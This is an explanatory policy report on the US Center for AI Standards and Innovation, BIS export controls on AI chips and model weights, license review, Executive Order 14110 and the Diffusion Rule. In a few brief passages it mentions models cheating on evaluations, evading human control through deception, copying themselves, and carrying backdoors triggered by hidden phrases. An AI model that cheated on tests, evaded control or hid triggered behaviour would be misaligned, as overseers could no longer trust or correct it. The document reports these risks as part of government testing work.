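# The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and US export controls

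## The testing center, the export-control bureau and what a voice in controls would mean

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ("the center") is an office of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it in June 2025 in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches President Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence", which he began using in September 2026, as Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

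The same department houses the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. These controls cover advanced AI chips, and in June 2026 BIS also briefly required a license for two AI models from the developer Anthropic. The center is the government's main civilian team for measuring what AI models can do, and BIS decides which foreign buyers may have the hardware to build them. The center cannot grant or refuse an export license, and the head of BIS has no authority over the center's testing. It is unclear what the center gains, if anything, from being in the same department as BIS.

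### NIST and its voluntary standards

The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988, according to Counsel Stack's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, an entry on a legal reference site. The Secretary of Commerce has assigned NIST functions that mostly involve getting people to measure the same thing in the same way. The Department of Commerce's order *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2016) lists them, including looking after weights and measures, accrediting laboratories, sitting on an advisory board for DNA testing, supporting research on detecting methamphetamine and developing benchmark tests for high-performance computers.

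Its standards are legally voluntary and become binding only when someone else adopts them, such as Congress in a statute or a purchasing office in a contract. Counsel Stack calls NIST a nonregulatory agency, which describes its character correctly but is slightly too strong as a legal claim. Under the 2016 order, the NIST director may issue regulations needed for the assigned functions, and a few of those functions involve rules, such as those on safety markings for toy guns. The order predates the center, and none of the functions it assigns concerns licensing AI models or exports.

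Developers are presumably more willing to share unreleased models with the center because it is not a regulator and has no coercive power. They would probably be less willing if the center routinely sent its findings to BIS, which can restrict their sales. Giving the center more say in export controls might therefore reduce the access to models that makes its advice valuable.

### From an agreement to a report

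The center's work on an American model starts with an agreement. NIST's official page on the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators among the center's tasks. NIST can use a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party, and has announced one between the center and the nonprofit OpenMined. It has also announced a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, on evaluating AI during procurement. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, on the website Knowledge Hub Media, reports testing agreements with those three developers.

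The institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models both before and after public release. Access before release matters a great deal for any use in policy, because if testing starts on release day, customers, including foreign ones, already have the model when the results arrive.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it behaves. To test cybersecurity skills, testers might give the model a set of programs with known flaws and count how many it finds and exploits. To test safeguards, they try to get it to comply with requests it should refuse. Raw scores need checking because a model can sometimes reach the right answer by a route the testers never intended. The center's research blog post *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* discusses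 this problem. The center says it focuses on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It leads the unclassified evaluations and works on methods and joint assessments with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

Finally, the testers write up their findings. They decide separately whether to give them to the developer, pass them to other agencies or publish them. The center's list of tasks includes no duty to publish results and no promise to send them to any particular office. The list of agencies it is to coordinate with is open-ended but does not name BIS.

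The center can test open-weight models without an agreement, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, but it gets no early access. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The center's job has for some time included much more than safety testing. These evaluations are part of its assignment to assess the capabilities of American and rival systems, how widely people adopt foreign ones, and whether those contain backdoors or serve foreign influence. The center is also to represent US interests abroad against what the administration regards as burdensome foreign regulation.

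### How an export control works

BIS administers controls through the Export Administration Regulations, which define an export more broadly than everyday usage does. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. It also includes a "deemed export", the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague may need a license. The deemed-export provision excludes object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs.

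Whether an export needs a license depends first on the item and its destination. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of specific items, each with a classification number. Other items subject to the regulations are classified as EAR99 and mostly do not need a license. A company that is unsure how its product is classified can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer.

BIS adds an item to the list by publishing a rule. In July 2026, for example, it announced that it would add certain gun suppressors from November 20, 2026, moving them from the State Department's munitions list. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, certain exports will then need a license, as will certain releases of the related software and technology to foreign persons.

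The buyer's identity can also trigger a license requirement. The Entity List contains people and organizations that the government reasonably believes are involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in them. According to BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, a sale to a listed party can require a license even when the item could otherwise be exported without one. An exporter may always apply, but BIS generally applies a presumption of denial.

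Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, shipped about $126 million worth of machines through its Korean subsidiary to a listed Chinese company without a license. In February 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows.

Whether an item needs a license can also depend on its intended use. Any item subject to the regulations needs one, whatever the destination, if the exporter knows it will be used to make chemical or biological weapons. A similar rule on military intelligence covers China and Russia, among other countries. Under that rule, BIS may also tell an individual exporter that a license is required because the risk of military-intelligence use is unacceptable.

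That individual notice is called an is-informed letter. It immediately binds the company that receives it, and BIS doesn't have to publish a rule first. Each letter is specific to its recipient. According to the law firm Venable (2024), BIS specifies in the letter which items or activities now need a license and how it will judge applications, from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. A recipient that goes ahead without a required license violates the regulations.

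BIS has used the letters to act before a rule is ready. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS sent some to chip companies in 2022, before it issued broad controls on chip exports to China that October. In the same article, a lawyer named Fischer complained that one company may get a letter while its competitor gets none and can keep selling.

The letter is the hardest instrument for the center to influence. The center has no draft to comment on and no fixed period in which to submit a test result, so a finding can affect the letter only if it already exists and somebody at BIS knows about it.

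### Who reviews a license application

An ordinary application moves more slowly and gives agencies outside the bureau more chances to object. *Part 750* of BIS's regulations, in its March 2026 text, governs the process. BIS examines the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, or let BIS handle certain types without them. (The text still lists the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the government abolished in 1999.) An agency that wants a denial has to give reasons and cite their legal basis. If an agency doesn't respond within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection.

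Disagreements climb a ladder:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the agencies | 9 | 9 |
| Agencies recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of the Operating Committee settles a disagreement | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 | 74 |
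| The Export Administration Review Board, with the Secretary of Commerce in the chair, votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to the 90 days BIS has to resolve an application or refer it to the President. A case can take longer because some delays don't count toward the limit, such as a check on the buyer abroad or a delay the applicant agrees to.

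NIST is not on the list of reviewing departments. The regulations provide for four expert groups to help the agencies with technical cases, covering missile technology, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft, but none covers AI. BIS may consult any department or agency about any application and may refer applications to others where appropriate. A licensing officer can therefore ask for the center's opinion, but the procedure doesn't require the officer to ask or to wait for an answer.

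The statute behind the regulations is just as open. In govinfo's *§ 4814. Administration of export controls*, Congress directs the President to rely on the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of other agencies "as appropriate". That phrase could cover the center, as it could almost any other agency.

### Where the two chains of command meet

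BIS and NIST have separate heads of the same rank. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler as of July 2026, heads BIS. The NIST director is also the Under Secretary for Standards and Technology. The President appoints both with the Senate's consent. A 2018 Department of Commerce organization chart shows them side by side under the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. The center is one level lower, inside NIST, where the director supervises all programs.

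The Secretary of Commerce can direct how both BIS and NIST use their delegated powers. The Department of Commerce's order *Under Secretary for Industry and Security* (2022) delegates the Secretary's export-control powers to the head of BIS but keeps the Secretary's right to give policy guidance and direction on their use. The NIST director's delegated powers are likewise subject to the Secretary's policies and directives. BIS has some advantage in the license review because the chair of the Operating Committee, who makes the first ruling on a dispute, works under a BIS assistant secretary.

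If the center thought that BIS had misjudged an AI question, it could not appeal under the licensing rules. It could try to persuade BIS directly, or it could go through the NIST director to the Secretary. Defense has a stronger formal position than the center, even though it is outside Commerce, because it has the right to review applications and can force a case up to the President.

This arrangement supports two different expectations. One is that being in the same department will let the center's technical knowledge inform the controls. Someone deciding on chip exports would like to know how good the buyer's models are and what they could do with more computing power, and the center employs people who measure such things. The Secretary they share can tell them to help without negotiating with another department.

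The other expectation is that a trade department will skew testing to promote competitiveness. The Secretary who can order the center to advise BIS can also favor tests that make American products look good, or keep an unfavorable result from being published. The mission statement in the Department of Commerce's *Bureau of Industry and Security* already puts economic objectives and US technology leadership alongside national security, and the center's tasks include assessing international competition in AI.

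The center might give BIS accurate findings about Chinese models and still come under pressure over which models to test and what to emphasize. Evidence of a competitive purpose is also weaker than it seems, because both offices' written assignments include competition. The evidence would need to show that this purpose changed a test, a result or the decision to release it.

### Four questions for a decision

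Sharing a building, or a Secretary, is not yet a voice. For any particular export decision, four questions help to establish whether the center had one:

1. Was its role written down? A rule, an order or a formal agreement gives the testers a claim to take part that survives a change of staff.
2. Did its findings arrive before the decision? Later findings can justify a control or prompt a revision, but they cannot have informed it.
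3. Did the findings change the decision? This means the outcome or its conditions, and it is usually the hardest to show.
4. Could the center publish what it found? If so, outsiders can compare the evidence with the decision, and a Secretary who dislikes a result will find it harder to bury.

A "no" to one question does not settle the others. The center could have influence through private advice without a written role or anything in print, or it could have a seat on a committee that ignores its advice.

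Here is an invented example. An American company applies on March 2 to sell 20,000 AI chips to a cloud provider abroad. BIS registers the application that day and refers it to Defense, Energy and State on March 11. The cloud provider's largest customer is an AI developer. The center tested the developer's open-weight model over the winter and found it unusually good at breaking into computer networks. A licensing officer at BIS happens to know one of the testers and learns of the result in a phone call on March 20. Defense recommends denial, State recommends approval, and Energy sends no recommendation, so BIS counts it as having no objection. On April 22 the chair of the Operating Committee approves the sale on condition that the developer gets no access to the chips. The center publishes its evaluation in May, without the details of the break-ins.

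The center had no written role here, and its only link to the decision was a tester whom the officer knew. Its findings arrived in time, with about a month to spare. It is unclear whether they changed the decision. The condition fits them well, but Defense may have asked for it based on its own intelligence, and this can't be determined without the file. The center could publish at least part of its findings.

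Small changes to the story alter the answers. If the tests had finished on April 30, they could not have influenced the license. If BIS had instead sent the company an is-informed letter on March 3, there would have been no review during which to make the phone call. A journalist who looked into the case in June would find little beyond the published evaluation, because export law generally keeps license applications confidential. The phone call would have left no public trace, so the lack of a record would not show that BIS never asked.

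## The first attempt to join model testing and export controls, 2023 to 2025

In the invented case, a test result reached BIS only because two officials happened to know each other. The Biden administration had tried to build a more formal route. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to write guidance for testing advanced AI models and to make developers report their test results to the government. In January 2025 the department added export controls on the largest models themselves.

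### Two jobs in one department

The order gave the first job to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. Within 270 days, NIST had to produce guidance on red-teaming, a structured search for a model's flaws in which testers often act as attackers. It also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The order's sections on testing and reporting mention NIST but not the center, which Commerce set up soon afterwards.

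For the second job, the Secretary had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These sections don't name BIS either. BIS got the work because Commerce had already delegated to it the President's powers under the Defense Production Act, a law on preparing industry for national defense. Commerce, rather than the order, therefore divided the work between BIS and the center.

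One clause connected the two jobs by requiring developers to report to Commerce the results of any red-team tests they ran based on NIST's guidance. The clause comes closer to giving the testers a written role than anything in the licensing rules, but it doesn't cover the center's own evaluations or make the center responsible for interpreting the companies' results for BIS.

The reports were also due first, in January 2024, six months before the guidance. Until the guidance came out, companies were to report any red-teaming they had done on these dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

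The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria counts even if it has safeguards against such uses.

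Nobody can apply the last part of this definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, but the government wanted to hear about training runs in advance. The order therefore used computing power as a provisional trigger. The Secretary was to replace or update the thresholds in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. NIST wasn't on that list, though the Secretary could have consulted it.

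Under the order, Commerce also had to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of those services would have to supply the same information. A customer who rents computing power this way doesn't import any chips, so controls on chip shipments may not cover the transaction.

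### What BIS wanted to know

BIS started with a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule requiring regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. But BIS estimated that only zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

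BIS kept the order's threshold for models and changed the definition of a large computing cluster:

| | Order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | The same, in a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
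| Network connecting the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the cluster | A single data center | No such condition |

The threshold for a training run measured the total number of arithmetic operations, while the threshold for a cluster measured how fast the machines could perform them. Exceeding either threshold was enough to trigger a report. Under the proposal, multiplying two numbers and adding a third counted as two operations, so a company couldn't halve its total by counting them as one.

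A company whose cluster has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would need at least 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the reporting threshold for a training run. Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum, the company would need about 29 days. A three-week run at that rate would use about 7 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold, but a six-week run would use about 1.5 × 10^26, and the company would have to report it.

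The proposal set four notification dates, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering plans for the following six months. If the six-week run were due to begin on August 1, the company would therefore email BIS by April 15. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one.

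In May, however, the company has no trained model to test. It can describe its plans and its security, but it can't report test results until a later round. If it finishes training in mid-September and releases the model two weeks later, BIS might not see the results until after the release. The quarterly schedule worked well for warning the government that a large model was coming, but was less suited to gathering evidence for a decision about whether to allow the model's export.

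The questions were to cover the company's training activities, who owned and possessed the model's weights (its trained parameters), how the company protected them, the results of red-team tests, and anything else about safety, reliability or national security. BIS closely followed the order on test results but dropped the words tying the tests to NIST's guidance. The proposal mentions neither NIST nor the center.

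That omission weakened the only written connection between the testers and the reports. It doesn't show that BIS meant to exclude the center, because the order was still in force and BIS could ask for more than the proposal listed. The order also called for reports to the federal government as a whole, so BIS could have shared them, though the proposal didn't require it to.

BIS justified the reports as a study of the defense industry, not as an export control. It argued that makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software were already using AI, and that more capable models would improve their products further. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable, and how well they would resist an attack. The government also had to prepare for adversaries using them to develop weapons, according to BIS.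 The agency added that, under the Defense Production Act, the international competitiveness of American industry affects national defense. Competition was therefore part of the official case for collecting safety results well before the center was renamed in 2025.

Outsiders would have learned little from the answers, because the Act forbids officials to publish or disclose such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Developers had good reason to want that protection, since the answers would describe unreleased models and the security around them. The restriction would also have prevented anyone outside the government from comparing a company's test results with BIS's later actions.

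Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to thresholds based on computing power in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The main weakness of such thresholds is that they measure the computing power used to train a model rather than what the model can do. A developer with better methods can build a dangerous model below the threshold, and another can use far more computing power on a harmless one. However, a company can estimate its total before training starts, and two people who count the same run should get about the same number. A sensible compromise is to use computing power to decide which models to examine and tests to decide what to do about them. The order used computing power to select models but left the government to work out how to act on the test results.

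### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to coordinate government tests. Its subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The center chaired the taskforce, and its announcement listed initial members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. BIS was not listed, but it may have joined later or taken part informally, so the list doesn't show how much contact the two offices had.

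The taskforce still gave the center a possible way to influence export decisions. Defense and Energy both review license applications, and either could have used the joint tests in its recommendations. On paper, the center had closer ties to these two departments than to Commerce's own licensing bureau.

### Licenses for chips and model weights

A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader export control, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters didn't have to comply with most of it until May 15. They had until January 2026 to comply with three paragraphs of the conditions for approved data centers (BIS, 2025).

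The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, as the law firm Kelley Drye explained in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). How hard the license would be to get depended on the destination. Kharon, a research company that covers sanctions and export controls, described three tiers of countries. Access was easiest for close allies and hardest for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Most of the world was in between.

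The requirement had several exceptions. One covered small orders, up to about 1,700 chips according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS also revised a program that approved data center operators in advance, so they wouldn't need a license for each shipment. In return, operators had to accept security requirements for storing the chips.

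The rule required authorization to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it also covered some weights produced abroad. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The rule excluded open-weight models because a license requirement can't stop foreign buyers from getting weights they can already download.

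The reporting proposal used the same figure of 10^26. If both rules had been in force, BIS could have learned of a large training run months before the export control applied to the finished weights. That would have linked the department's information collection to its export controls, but testing would have remained separate from both, because the weight control depended on the amount of computation used in training. The control would not have covered a smaller model even if the center had found it dangerous, and a reassuring test would not have exempted a larger model from the license requirement.

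The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, later described the rule in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), listing the weight control, the chip licenses, the exceptions, the warning signs for exporters and the data center program. None of those descriptions includes a task for NIST or the center. Security conditions can draw on NIST's cybersecurity standards, as many federal requirements do, but protecting a data center is different from evaluating a model. The center may also have advised BIS on the threshold during drafting, which such a list would not show.

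The case for the rule was that the United States could offer access in exchange for security. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025), BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. A worldwide requirement also makes it harder for a Chinese buyer to get chips through a third country, because the exporter needs permission to ship there too. The argument for controlling both chips and model weights is that chip controls alone would have little effect if an adversary could obtain the finished weights.

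American AI companies and allied governments argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Kharon reported that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, was among the most prominent opponents. Countries in the middle tier also objected that the United States was treating them as less trustworthy than its closest allies, although they were not its adversaries. BIS itself adopted this objection under the Trump administration, arguing that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

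Part of this dispute was over how foreign buyers would respond. Supporters expected them to accept the conditions because they had no comparable alternative to American chips, while critics expected them to look for one. The rule never operated long enough to test either prediction.

### Revocation, non-enforcement and rescission

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct. BIS had not yet finalized its reporting proposal, and the revocation removed the instruction that the proposal was meant to carry out. It did not repeal the Defense Production Act, on which BIS had also relied, so a later administration could try to collect similar reports without a new law from Congress.

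The testing guidance was also still a draft when the order, the legal basis for both halves of the arrangement, was revoked. In January 2025 NIST published a revised draft on managing the risk that people misuse dual-use foundation models, with new appendices on chemical and biological risks and on cyber risks. NIST accepted comments until March 15, almost two months after the revocation.

The Diffusion Rule survived the revocation because it rested on export-control law. On May 13, 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith (2025), another law firm, reported that Under Secretary Kessler had told BIS staff not to enforce it in the meantime. Commerce based its decision on the controls' drawbacks for American innovation and global dominance in AI, not on any new finding about what the models could do.

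BIS did not formally rescind the rule for another 18 months. GAO noted that the two versions of the bureau's press release differed. According to the web page, Commerce had "announced" a rescission, but according to the PDF, it had "initiated" one. Commerce later confirmed that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce argued that it was not, because a court would treat the release as a first step rather than a final action. GAO replied in May 2026 that this test applies to lawsuits against agencies, not to congressional oversight. It accepted that the planned rescission was unfinished, but concluded that the instruction not to enforce the existing rule was itself a rule because it already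 suspended obligations for everyone the existing rule covered.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring an enforcement case.

BIS had meanwhile drafted a replacement. It sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). This appears to be the draft described in Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. That draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country. Commerce had promised a few days before the withdrawal not to return to the Biden framework.

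The attempt formally ended on November 19, 2026, when a new rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect. The new rule rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed the control on model weights, the exceptions and the data center program, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS's press release (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the new rule, so being in Commerce evidently didn't guarantee even BIS the main role in writing its own regulations.

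The weight control was therefore still law, though BIS was not enforcing it, when BIS restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

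## The June 2025 change from safety institute to standards center

President Trump left the AI Safety Institute in place when he revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but its future looked doubtful. On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs at any moment, and it described the institute as "gutted". Fortune (2025) repeated reports that NIST might dismiss up to 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees and judged the institute "effectively done for". The dismissals had not yet happened when these articles appeared.

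In early March 2025, NIST sent a revised research agreement to the institute's consortium, a group of outside organizations that worked with the institute on guidelines. According to Biometric Update, NIST told the scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. So NIST was already dropping the word "safety" when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3 that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept the office inside NIST and gave it six functions.

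### Lutnick's statement

In the press release, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He said the center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while making sure the systems met national security standards.

The complaint doesn't fit the institute well, because the institute had never regulated anyone. BIS's chip rules would be a more natural target, and BIS had announced the end of the Diffusion Rule three weeks earlier. But Lutnick didn't say which regulations he meant.

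The day after the announcement, Carvão (2025), a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick seemed to be both holding companies to national security standards and freeing them from those standards. But "these standards" probably refers to the censorship and regulations in the previous sentence, in which case there is no contradiction.

"Evaluate and enhance" matters more for the center's work, because a tester should be indifferent to how a product scores, while an office that promotes the product has a stake in the result. NIST has long had a mild form of this conflict, since it measures things partly to help industry. The safety institute had also justified its work as a way to support innovation. The Commerce Department argued in its May 2024 release on the institute's strategic vision that "safety fosters innovation". Under Lutnick,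 innovation became the stated purpose, with security as a condition.

### The old mission and the new functions

The institute's 2024 vision rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) summarizes the institute's core missions as standardized metrics for advanced AI, work with other countries on reducing risks, and better methods of safety testing. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, also emphasized watermarking AI-generated content so that people can distinguish it from authentic content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

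| Area | The institute | The center from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | Voluntary, with developers | Voluntary, with developers and outside evaluators |
| Measurement | Metrics and testing methods for safety | Guidelines for measuring and improving security |
| Risks | Model risks in general, including long-term ones | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
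| AI-generated content | Watermarking | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not among the core missions | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Reducing risks together with allies | Opposing burdensome regulation and securing US dominance of AI standards |

The center kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests had already focused on national security before Trump took office, as the membership of the TRAINS taskforce shows. But the center leads only the unclassified tests. Their results are easier to publish, but they may leave out the details that an export official would most want.

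Commerce didn't define "demonstrable", but the word most naturally means that testers can show the danger in an experiment, for example by counting how many software flaws a model exploits. The revoked order had also covered models that copy themselves or evade human control, which none of the center's three examples covers. The words "such as" leave room for those risks, though, and a test in which a model copies itself to another computer would demonstrate the risk about as well as a cybersecurity test does. Carvão and colleagues object that a focus on security is easy to measure but potentially narrow, while "safety" implies a broader commitment to minimizing harm, including in the long term.

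The assessments of foreign AI were the largest addition. Commerce told the center to include a search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model that appear only in response to a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase in a user's request. Testers who don't know the trigger may see only normal behavior. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* still listed the feasibility of detecting backdoors as a research topic.

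The duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation is different, because no test can establish that a rule is burdensome. Suppose an allied government wants to require developers to submit their models for testing before release. The center runs such tests itself, by agreement with developers, so it would be well placed to advise on them. But it might also have to oppose the requirement on behalf of American companies. Foreign officials would then have reason to wonder whether its technical advice was impartial or meant to protect those companies.

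### The sentence about BIS

In the last sentence of the press release, the Department of Commerce wrote that the center would stay in NIST and "regularly collaborate and coordinate" with other parts of NIST, "as well as other bureaus within the Department of Commerce, including BIS".

BIS is the only bureau outside NIST that Commerce named in the release. Commerce wrote that the center would "continue to operate within NIST and regularly collaborate", but it is unclear whether the center and BIS were already collaborating, because "continue" may or may not apply to "collaborate". Commerce gave no subject or schedule for this collaboration, though it did say that the center would coordinate with Defense and other agencies outside Commerce to develop methods and carry out evaluations.

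Later versions of the text are vaguer. A week after the announcement, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, presented the change to the agency's advisory committee. His slides, which NIST (2025) published, refer only to "other Commerce bureaus". That may only be because slides are brief, and SSTI, an organization that follows science and technology policy, kept the reference to BIS in its summary. The center's own page, as of late 2026, repeats the six functions almost word for word but omits the closing sentence, which contained the only mention of BIS.

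Neither text creates a duty to consult, which would specify who must ask whom, at what point in a decision, and what happens if they don't. The licensing rules do specify this for Defense, Energy and State. The head of BIS's licensing arm named the same three departments as close partners in testimony published by the Commerce Department (2024). Even these departments have limited rights, and GAO has argued that consulting them before changing or removing license conditions would help ensure that decisions fully reflect national security risks.

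NIST has formalized coordination on AI testing before, in a 2024 memorandum with the Energy Department covering safety research and the testing of advanced models. The Energy Department's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) announced the agreement that October. The Commerce Secretary can order BIS and the center to cooperate without a memorandum, but he can end that cooperation just as easily.

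The June sentence is therefore a step toward a written role for the center in export controls. A tester who calls BIS can cite it as a reason for the call, but it doesn't entitle her to see an application or receive an answer.

### Assignments in the AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The center later counted seventeen assignments for itself in the plan. They range from organizing meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year to helping the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, with a program on understanding how models work. Others bear on national security and come close to the subject of export controls. The full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) shows which offices the White House named for each:

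| Assignment | Offices named |
|---|---|
| Test advanced models for national security risks | The center, with agencies expert in weapons and cyber risks |
| Assess adversaries' models and the state of AI competition | The center, with national security agencies |
| Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign AI projects | Intelligence agencies, Energy, the center, the National Security Council and the White House science office |
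| Explore ways to verify the location of AI chips | Commerce, the White House science office and the National Security Council, with industry |
| Improve enforcement of chip controls worldwide | Commerce, with intelligence officials |
| Develop controls on components of chipmaking equipment | Commerce |
| Get allies to adopt US export controls | Commerce and Defense |

In the plan, the White House assigned work on models to the center and work on chips to the Commerce Department as a whole. It mentioned BIS only once, in a passage about countries where BIS has no export control officer to check on buyers. "Commerce" can include both offices, so the Secretary could bring the center into any of the chip assignments, but the plan contains no instruction to do so.

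Under the plan, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the White House science office are involved in both the center's evaluations and export enforcement. An official at one of them might read the center's assessment of a Chinese developer and also discuss smuggled chips with Commerce. The plan's most visible link between the center's findings and export enforcement therefore runs through offices outside Commerce, even though Commerce is responsible for both.

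The separation could weaken the location checks, which are meant to detect chips that a buyer has moved to a prohibited country. One possible method is to time how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Light travels about 3,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that responds within that time can be at most about 1,500 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A smuggler would try to defeat the check, perhaps by having another machine near the server respond in the chip's place. Security testers routinely look for that kind of weakness, and the center employs some. But according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025), the plan assigns this task to Commerce together with the White House and industry, and doesn't mention the testers.

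Researchers at the think tank IAPS welcomed location checks, which they expected to give BIS better information. They also welcomed the monitoring of foreign AI projects, because many policymakers had seemed completely surprised by the Chinese developer DeepSeek even though some public sources had pointed to its significance months earlier. Better warning would be useful to BIS too, but BIS isn't among the five recipients or contributors the plan lists for that intelligence.

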